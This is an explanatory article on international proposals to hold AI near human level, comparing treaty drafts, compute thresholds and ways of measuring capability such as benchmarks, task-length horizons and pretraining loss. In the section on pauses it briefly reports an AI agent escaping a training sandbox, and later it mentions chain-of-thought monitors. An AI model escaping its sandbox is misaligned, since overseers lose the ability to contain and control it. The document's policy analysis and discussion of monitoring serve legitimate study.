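# Proposals for international limits that hold AI at roughly human level

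## What would a human-level cap on AI limit?

A proposed human-level cap on artificial intelligence (AI) would bar everyone, including companies, universities and armies, from building AI much more capable than people across all kinds of tasks. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted versions of it since 2023, and in November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for related limits. Most of the drafts are international, because one country stopping alone would not keep AI below the cap for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

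A human-level cap would apply to general-purpose AI, meaning a system that handles many kinds of task, once that system does nearly all of them better than people can. In principle, it would not affect single-purpose systems, such as the chess and Go programs that have beaten the best human players for years. Ability is hard to regulate directly because developers find out what a model can do only after they have built it. The proposals therefore limit things an inspector can measure, chiefly the computing power ("compute") used to make and run a model. Some also forbid research that would make the next model better.

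### How developers make and run a model

A general-purpose model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in text or other data. Developers set the weights in two stages, pretraining and post-training. Running the finished model is called inference.

Pretraining starts from random weights. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes how the model receives a sequence from a large body of data and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, computes an error score and adjusts the weights to make the true sequence a little more likely. It repeats this on more data an enormous number of times.

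The error score for each token is its surprisal, −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave the true token. A token the model rated at one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token rated at one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The pretraining loss is the average surprisal over the whole text, and pretraining consists of reducing it. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as 2 raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8, equivalent to a blind choice among eight equally likely tokens.

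Models become skilled at chemistry and computer code during pretraining, even though it targets neither specifically, because knowing some chemistry helps to predict a chemistry textbook. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, calls it somewhat surprising that so simple a training target yields competence at seemingly unrelated tasks. A limit on general ability therefore has to apply to pretraining, since there is no separate component for dangerous skills that a developer could leave out.

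A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it has had post-training. The most important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer.

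How much ability comes from each stage matters for any limit, and people who follow the field closely disagree about it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. The pretraining scores he published were about the same for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) therefore attributes nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. The scores rest on a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. If Mowshowitz is right, a limit that measured only pretraining would have detected almost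 no change during years in which the models improved a great deal.

Inference leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model answers a request one token at a time, and each token uses compute. Developers can still improve performance at this stage by connecting the model to tools such as a web search or a calculator, or by writing "scaffolding", a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its earlier output into the next request. Faster hardware also makes the same model work faster, so Aguirre wants a limit on running speed as well as on training. Scher and colleagues' agreement would instead let people keep using existing models, and its inspectors would first determine whether a set of chips is running an old model or training a new one. The boundary between the two is somewhat blurred, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and scoring its output.

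Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is given as a total in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, and a speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the A100, a chip of that period. One A100 would need more than a thousand years to perform even 10²⁵ operations, while ten thousand of them at full speed would need five or six weeks. Training on that scale, even in secret, would probably require a very large building full of chips, and most enforcement schemes are based on this fact.

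Aguirre's estimate for inference uses leaked figures of about 560 trillion operations per token and a rate of about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought. At that rate, a GPT-4-class model would need a little under 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A legal text needs to define a FLOP carefully. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines it as an operation on 32-bit numbers, whereas Aguirre uses 16-bit numbers as the standard, and the same hardware can differ about tenfold in speed depending on the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the machine. A FLOP count also does not measure ability. Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit that is right today will be too generous in a few years.

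### What counts as human level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across the same range. Most authors in this debate would accept something close to both definitions, but they disagree about the qualifiers "capable", "nearly all" and "far", which in a treaty would determine which systems are legal.

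Miotti's draft treaty defines AGI as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Aguirre, in "Close the Gates", judged that GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 had reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. If so, Miotti's ban on human-level AI would have covered products already on sale. The treaty's compute limit, which is lower than the total used to train GPT-4, also suggests this. Scher and colleagues require human-level performance across all cognitive domains. Under that definition, a system that fell short of human level in one domain would not count as AGI, even if it far exceeded people in all the others. Definitions of superintelligence differ in a similar way. For Miotti it means exceeding human performance in "most or all domains", and for Scher and colleagues it means being substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

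A human-level cap would also have to specify which humans it means. Aguirre's 2023 essay describes systems better than nearly everyone, then better than the very best experts, then better than all of human civilisation, and a cap could be set at any of these levels. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which condenses his 2025 rewrite of the essay, calls "human-level AI" a poor definition for this reason, and adds that current AI already has some superhuman capabilities. Abilities as different as a chess program's and a chemist's can't be measured on a single scale. Aguirre instead defines the danger by a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

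Another difficulty is that AI progress may have no natural stopping point. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Aguirre, who wants to halt the development OpenAI is pursuing, similarly said in 2023 that general-purpose AI already existed and that nobody should count on a sudden step to something different in kind. If both are right, a cap has to set a threshold within a continuous progression, and negotiators will have to justify that threshold on grounds other than the term "AGI".

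Political usage has made the terms even less clear. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order President Trump issued in September 2026 officially rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across US federal agencies. Taken literally, that usage includes even simple systems such as spam filters, so a treaty would need its own definition of the term.

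### A cap, a pause, a conditional ban and a pacing rule

People often use "pause", "ban" and "limit" interchangeably for four rules that work quite differently.

A capability cap forbids any AI system above a stated level of general ability, whoever builds it, and has no end date. Aguirre proposed such a cap in 2023, with an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train a neural network and a bound on its running speed. Under his proposal, humanity could still build superhuman systems later, once it judges them safe enough, but the limit would not lapse by itself and nobody would have a standing right to have it lifted.

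A pause stops work for a time. The work later resumes from where it left off, with no limit on how far it may then go. In a small example from September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its own most capable models, with no other company bound by the halt, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying that the halt came "at a real competitive cost". By OpenAI's later account, it lasted from September 20 to October 1.

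A conditional ban lasts until someone shows that its conditions have been met. Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency may lift the compute threshold if it acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of how that prohibition could work, and they expect it might last for decades. The statement's test is harder to pass because it requires public support, whereas an agency can weigh evidence and vote in private. If the required evidence is never found, a conditional ban has the same effect as a permanent cap.

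Pacing proposals limit how fast AI capability grows. The clearest example, and the oldest of the main texts, is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested that the leading developers might agree to hold the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. Alternatively, major governments could set up a joint project that takes in many of the existing efforts. A new organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would back the agreement. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would have to admit inspectors, submit to audits and safety tests, and accept restrictions on deployment and security. Projects below a significant capability threshold would not need a licence or an audit. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual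 countries could then follow.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they did not propose to prevent it. They thought stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the rewards are so large, the cost of building it falls each year and the number of groups working on it keeps rising. This is a serious objection to any cap, but it also applies to their own proposal. An agency that holds developers to a yearly rate of progress must find hidden training runs just as reliably as one that enforces a fixed ceiling. A yearly rate restricts the parties less, though, so fewer of them would have a reason to cheat.

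OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* again favours an international body to help coordinate the leading AI efforts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* says the body could slow development.

Suppose that in 2035 a company wants to train a system better than the best experts in every field, and nobody has yet shown how to keep such a system under control. A cap at human level would forbid the training. A conditional ban would also forbid it, but only until someone proved that the system could be controlled. A two-year pause that began in 2030 would already have expired. A pacing rule would delay human-level AI, but it would let the company go ahead if the new system were only a modest step up from the last one.

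Actual drafts mix these elements. Miotti's treaty combines a fixed threshold with yearly reviews and a way to lift it, and OpenAI's 2026 limits would loosen as safety methods improve.

### The proposals in order

- May 2023: OpenAI suggests a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability and an international inspectorate for the most powerful projects.
- November 2023: Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, publishes the first version of "Close the Gates", with its indefinite limits on the compute that developers may use to train and run a neural network.
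- November 2023: Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, puts a compute cap and a ban on human-level AI into treaty articles.
- 2025: Aguirre rewrites the essay as Keep the Future Human, which adds strict liability and tiered regulation to the compute caps.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draft an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a halt to large training runs and to research that advances towards superintelligence.
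- November 2026: OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, without, as Constantin notes, saying where the first limit should lie or who would check it.

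## Which systems would be allowed and which forbidden?

Every draft would allow chess engines and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The drafts differ on general-purpose systems, and a product licensed under one can be a crime under another. They differ most on agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, judges a system by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (the breadth of tasks it can handle or learn) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He argued that only humans then combined all three at a high level. A machine that did so could replace people outright, and he expects the most acute dangers to come from this "triple-intersection".

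An appendix to the essay explains when each property counts as strong:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. GPT-4 does not.
- Generality is strong if a system handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, does not.
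- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range. AlphaFold and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

The rules are stricter for systems with more of the strong properties. A system with one of them needs no permission for training, and the checks before release depend on its risks. With two, the developer must register the system with a national authority, and the system must pass independent safety audits. With three, the authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the developer must later show, among other things, that the system has an off-switch nobody can remove. Aguirre would forbid any model above a fixed compute limit, whatever its properties, until countries agreed to raise the limit.

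Aguirre calls the systems he wants to keep "Tool AI". Most of them lack at least one of the three properties. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can do little else, while DeepMind's AlphaGo is brilliant at only one game, Go. Systems with two strong properties are more useful and harder to manage. An "oracle", for example, answers difficult questions in any field but takes no action itself. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that they are safe.

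A powerful general system can also count as a tool if its developer can guarantee human control. People would have to make the important decisions, and wherever the system acted alone, the developer would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure, as engineers already do in other safety-critical fields. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof that an AI system has certain properties, such as that a person can shut it down. When he wrote, such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties.

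Above all this, the essay sets two "gates". The first bars full AGI, which Aguirre defines as a system that does essentially all human cognitive work, on its own, at least as well as the top experts. He admits this threshold is very high, since no single person could meet it. The second bars superintelligence, which is more capable still. The gates would not bar systems that match a typical professional, or even an expert in most fields. His cap is therefore at the top of the human range, and he says that hard global limits could keep AI's general capability "to approximately human level".

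A compute cap enforced by international agreement would block superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that the cap probably wouldn't stop AGI unless it were quite low, so he relies on liability and licensing for that. He argues for prohibiting full AGI, but under his rules a developer who stayed under the compute limit and satisfied the regulator could lawfully build a system with all three properties. He hopes the legal risk will deter companies until they can make such a system trustworthy.

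### Treaties that name what they forbid

Miotti's draft treaty is blunter and would require states to prohibit the development and use of "dangerous artificial intelligence systems" for both civilian and military purposes. The term explicitly includes human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, along with any other AI that poses severe global or national security risks. The definition of human-level AI doesn't depend on autonomy, so the treaty would ban even an oracle that only answered questions if it reached human level across a wide variety of tasks.

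That definition excludes narrow systems, meaning those confined to a specific domain. The security clause could still cover some of them, such as a model that designs pathogens. Aguirre would similarly put an expert virology system in a higher tier, even if it were narrow and passive.

MIRI aims its drafts only at superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing. It also requires states to refrain from activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows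 how much more progress would produce it.

Scher and colleagues, whose proposed agreement also comes from MIRI, leave a similar safety margin. They want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They don't know what scale of training would reach that point, and they think a limit set too high would do enormous harm, so they propose a conservative limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for any new training run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The agreement would forbid new training runs of that size but let people keep using DeepSeek-R1, so a model's legality would depend partly on when it was trained.

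Only two of these proposals, Miotti's and Aguirre's, are human-level caps in the full sense. Miotti's explicitly sets the cap at human level, but its loose definition probably puts the cap below what most people would call human level. Aguirre's sets the cap near the top of human ability and is firm only in forbidding superintelligence. The MIRI texts ban superintelligence, but they set their limits far enough below it to work as human-level caps in practice. Their training limit is a thousand times lower than the 10²⁷ FLOP in Aguirre's essay, so they would stop far more new models, even though Aguirre's wording forbids more.

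A compute limit alone would not hold AI at any particular level, because models trained under it would keep improving (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues expect this too, which is one reason their agreement also restricts research. Without the research restrictions, the agreement would slow AI progress but no longer cap it.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would not cap AI at human level or ban superintelligence. OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and assumes that someone will build systems above human level. It wants "evolving limits" on how far these systems get ahead of people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold of capability. Stopping a developer until the safeguards exist is a real restriction, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, was too harsh in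 calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But the proposal states no first threshold, so nobody can yet name a system that the rule would forbid.

### Four systems under three drafts

The table applies the other drafts to four kinds of system. It assumes that the chat assistant and the agent run on large general-purpose models with expert-level skills, and that the two specialised systems are small.

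| System | Aguirre | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chess engine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chat assistant | Allowed after registration and audits, if it is truly passive | Forbidden | Existing models allowed; new ones of that size forbidden |
| Agent that runs a software project for a week | Allowed only with a licence | Forbidden | Existing models allowed; new ones of that size forbidden |

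AlphaFold would easily be allowed because it is small as well as narrow. Aguirre puts its training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, which works out to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Miotti's regulations begin at 10²¹ FLOP and Scher and colleagues' monitoring at 10²². A protein model trained with a hundred times as much compute as AlphaFold would still be legal under both drafts, but its developer would have to meet safety regulations under Miotti's, and under Scher and colleagues' the coalition would have to approve and monitor the training run. The MIRI drafts don't automatically exempt narrow systems. The *Tentative Draft* lets a fifteen-member council grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and similar uses, including for training runs above the normal ceiling.

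In Aguirre's scheme, a chess engine has one strong property, intelligence. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and a range of video games, has two, because he also counts it as general. Its developer would therefore have to register it, which seems a heavy requirement for a game-playing program. Because the scheme treats generality as a matter of degree, a regulator would have to decide where, between one game and many, a system stops being narrow.

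The drafts differ on chat assistants. GPT-4 has only generality on Aguirre's list, but an assistant as capable as o3 also has intelligence. Miotti's treaty would forbid both because of the compute used to train them, since GPT-4's training alone used about twenty times his limit. It would also forbid either one on a second ground if it had reached human level at a wide variety of tasks. The MIRI drafts would let people keep the assistants they have and let developers retrain them a little, and the *Tentative Draft* limits each such run to 10²³ FLOP.

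For a week, the agent plans the work, writes and tests the code, and fixes its own mistakes without asking anyone. It has all three of Aguirre's properties, so he would require advance approval and strict liability. He would not ban it, because it cannot do all human cognitive work at the level of top experts. The MIRI drafts are more lenient, because they restrict training and research, and running an existing model as an agent is neither. The *Tentative Draft* even excludes prompting from the methods it counts as creating frontier models, because prompting does not change a model's weights. Under these drafts, a company could let the agent build a payroll system, but presumably not design the next AI model, since that would be forbidden research whoever did it.

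### Can a law separate narrow systems from general ones?

Critics can object that a system can easily move from one of these categories to another. It takes little software to turn a chat assistant into an agent. This software, called scaffolding or, by some writers, a wrapper, can carry out each step the model proposes, such as running code or searching the web, and return the result to the model. The model doesn't change, so an inspector who examined it alone could not tell whether it was being used as a chat assistant or as an agent.

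Aguirre's own essay contains evidence for this. In a table of abilities that AI still lacked, he notes that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". He gives a 90 per cent chance that human-level agency will come from combining existing models with known techniques, and a 5 per cent chance that it will need new techniques.

Whether a system is narrow can be just as hard to judge from what its developer trained it to do. Language models became general even though pretraining only teaches them to predict text. Aguirre observes that a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive a car reliably enough for public roads, although driving also looks like a narrow task. A developer trying to make a specialised product dependable may end up with a much broader system.

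Collections of narrow systems raise a further problem. In Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, many separate services, including one that develops new services, together reach the level of a superintelligence. Aguirre cites the model with approval, as a way to build powerful systems whose workings people can follow. None of the opaque parts would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable.

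But if some of those parts do AI research, a set of individually lawful tools could drive the runaway improvement the gates are meant to prevent. Such a system is safe because people understand and control how its parts connect. A regulator who checked each part separately would miss those connections, so regulators would have to inspect how a company uses its systems as well as what it has built.

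Aguirre concedes much of the objection in a footnote. He writes that staying out of the triple-intersection is "not as easy as one might like", because pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He would therefore have the law judge a system by what people could easily turn it into. His definition of strong autonomy includes systems that someone "can easily" adapt, and a passive system gets lighter treatment only if it would stay passive "even under modest modification".

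This closes the loophole, but it would leave very few systems in the category of general, intelligent and passive, which is where Aguirre's oracles belong. A wrapper of a few dozen lines is surely a modest modification. If it turns an expert-level chat assistant into a working agent, the assistant counts as autonomous from the day it goes on sale and needs the same licence as the agent in the table. To apply the word "easily", a regulator would also have to build the agent and see how well it worked. People put GPT-4 in wrappers soon after its release, and Aguirre still rates it weak in autonomy, presumably because the results were poor.

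Aguirre also suggests two ways to design models that resist conversion. The first is to train "myopic" models with little ability to plan. But according to the essay's table, wrappers can greatly improve planning, so an outsider might restore much of the ability the developer left out. The second is an oracle trained to avoid questions about what to do. Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will strip any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and this training could be removed too. The safeguard might last on a company's own locked servers, but probably not once the weights were public.

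The objection is much weaker against specialised systems. A wrapper can't make AlphaFold write software, because AlphaFold has learned only about proteins. Lawmakers could exempt small models of that kind with some confidence, but they could not rely on a lasting difference between a capable general assistant and an agent. Miotti's treaty avoids this problem by forbidding both.

Aguirre's compute cap applies whatever a developer calls the product, but it would not separate narrow AI from general AI. He expects that a developer with a fixed amount of compute might use half for general pretraining and half for a specialty. The resulting system would have superhuman skill in the specialty and "near-human general intelligence." He presents this as an attractive middle ground between narrow and general AI, but by his own test, a regulator would still have to judge how easily someone could make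 such a system act on its own.

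## Can anyone tell when an AI has reached the limit?

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

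A treaty that holds AI at human level needs a rule for systems this uneven. If the rule is based on a system's weakest ability, as Scher and colleagues' definition of AGI is, all six models are under the limit, and a developer could push mathematics or programming as far as it liked so long as the model stayed poor at something else. If the rule is based on the strongest ability, Claude is already over the limit. A rule based on average ability falls between these two, but the result depends on how each ability is weighted. Suppose a good professional scores 100 in every field, the legal limit is an average of 100, and a model scores 180 in mathematics and 40 in research judgement. The model averages 110 with equal weights, which is illegal, but 87 if judgement counts double, which is legal.

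Which rule makes sense depends on what the cap is for. If the fear is AI that no longer needs people, the weakest ability matters most, because a system can do without people only if it can handle every part of a job. A few strong abilities could be enough to create new weapons or carry out computer attacks, so the average hardly matters for those dangers. Both fears motivate the drafts, which is a reason to doubt that one number could ever define the limit.

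### Tests with a human pass mark

The most direct approach is to give AI systems the kind of test that people take and compare the scores. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten areas, following a standard psychological model of intelligence, and make each worth up to 10 of 100 points. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

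The definition specifies which humans "human level" refers to, and inspectors could test each area separately. But the total score hides uneven abilities, since a model that remembered nothing from one day to the next could still score 90. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it couldn't show whether an AI had reached a limit like Aguirre's, which is near the level of top experts.

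Ordinary test batteries quickly stop being useful for measuring AI progress. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

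This matters less for enforcing a cap than for tracking progress at the frontier. An inspector needs a test that separates systems just below the limit from systems just above it, so it does no harm if everything far above the limit gets the same score. The larger difficulty is that exam questions have short answers that a computer can mark, and models do best at that part of a job. Epoch's tasks came closer to real work, but people who knew the work had to grade them by hand. Inspectors from rival states would have to agree on what good research looks like and keep the tasks secret, because developers could train on anything they published.

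### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability in hours. It records how long human experts need for each of a set of software problems, then finds the model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. Task length is based on the expert's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

The measure is easy to understand but has already become imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. If a treaty had forbidden any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 was legal. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the estimate is imprecise because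 the set contains few very long tasks, METR has often had to guess how long those would take a person, and the newest models already pass most of the rest. Longer tasks would help, but an expert has to do each one first, and fifty month-long tasks would take more than four years of expert time.

In METR's next large update, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one open-ended task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored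 philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and developers find it much harder to apply to choosing a research direction. A time horizon measured on checkable software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well models do other kinds of work.

How poorly benchmark scores reflect AI's performance at real work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that forecasters estimate from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test problem, and the two kinds of figure may define a task differently. But a treaty that set its limit in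 hours would have to specify which tasks count, and on Naam's figures that choice could change a model's measured horizon by a factor of more than 30.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single number. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe the method, item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every test gets a difficulty D and every model an ability C, both on the same scale. In its simplest form the model's expected score on the test is

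1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should then score 50 per cent, a model 10 points above it 73 per cent, and one 30 points above it 95 per cent. Going from 30 to 40 points above adds only about three percentage points, so the test barely separates models at that level. The index therefore adds harder tests as models approach the top scores on older ones. Models can take different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough to link them.

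An index that combines many tests suits a treaty better than any single test, because a developer would find it hard to fake weakness on hundreds of tests. But an index averages a model's strengths and weaknesses, which can hide differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, yet Fable scored 17 points higher when Epoch graded both on Epoch's own work. No point on the scale marks human level. To find it, testers would have to give people many of the same tests. Scores also depend on which tests are included. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and the companion notes *Epoch AI* warn against comparing its scores directly with Epoch's public ones.

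### Pretraining loss

All of these measures need a finished model. Pretraining loss is available earlier, before reinforcement learning begins, and on 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies use it as a shared yardstick. OpenAI's chart shows it as log-perplexity, the average surprisal on text the model has never seen, in natural logarithms instead of bits, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains:

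L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. One bit of surprisal equals about 0.69 on this scale.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.83. More than two thirds of the total comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. If a better model gives that token 0.2 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 0.66.

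Pachocki puts the loss on OpenAI's main test text at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token about 37 per cent, GPT-4 about 40 per cent and the mathematical model about 47 per cent. (These are geometric means, because the loss is an average of logarithms.) The range that worries Pachocki corresponds to about 50 per cent. Only about ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from the mathematical model, so a legal limit based on loss would have to be accurate to the second decimal place.

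机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, gives Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss as a measure. Loss sums up a broad range of ability in one number, doesn't become less useful over time as tests do, and may reveal skills that nobody has thought to test for. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written working for signs of misconduct.

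*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four caveats: perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they aren't tied to evaluations anyone can act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and their lowest possible value is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, but nobody knows how much, so an inspector who sees a loss of 0.70 can't say how much room for improvement is left.

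Loss's detachment from practical evaluations is a bigger problem for a human-level cap than for a pacing rule. Nobody's job is to guess the next token, so a person's own score wouldn't help locate human level on the scale. Negotiators would have to find out which abilities appear at which loss, and people have a poor record of predicting this. Du (2024), who compared loss with performance on English and Chinese tasks, concludes that people can't predict all of a stronger model's abilities by extrapolating from weaker ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive where. Pachocki also admits he doesn't know what the next window will bring.

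The limit may arrive soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In November 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or about a year and a half at the old one.

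The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of ordinary research gains at once. If that explanation is right, the steep line reflects delayed gains, and extending it very far would be a mistake. A treaty body that had to choose a limit this winter would have no way to tell whether the explanation was correct.

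### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees serious drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

The two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. Anthropic's first Claude, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's. Comparing these directly would put the 2023 chatbot far ahead of OpenAI's best public model. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. If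 two models have the same total loss of 120 on a passage, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75.

An international agency could fix most of this. It could measure surprise per character instead of per token, and test every company's pretrained model on the same text, written after the models finished training. The companies would have to let the agency run those models, which they guard closely.

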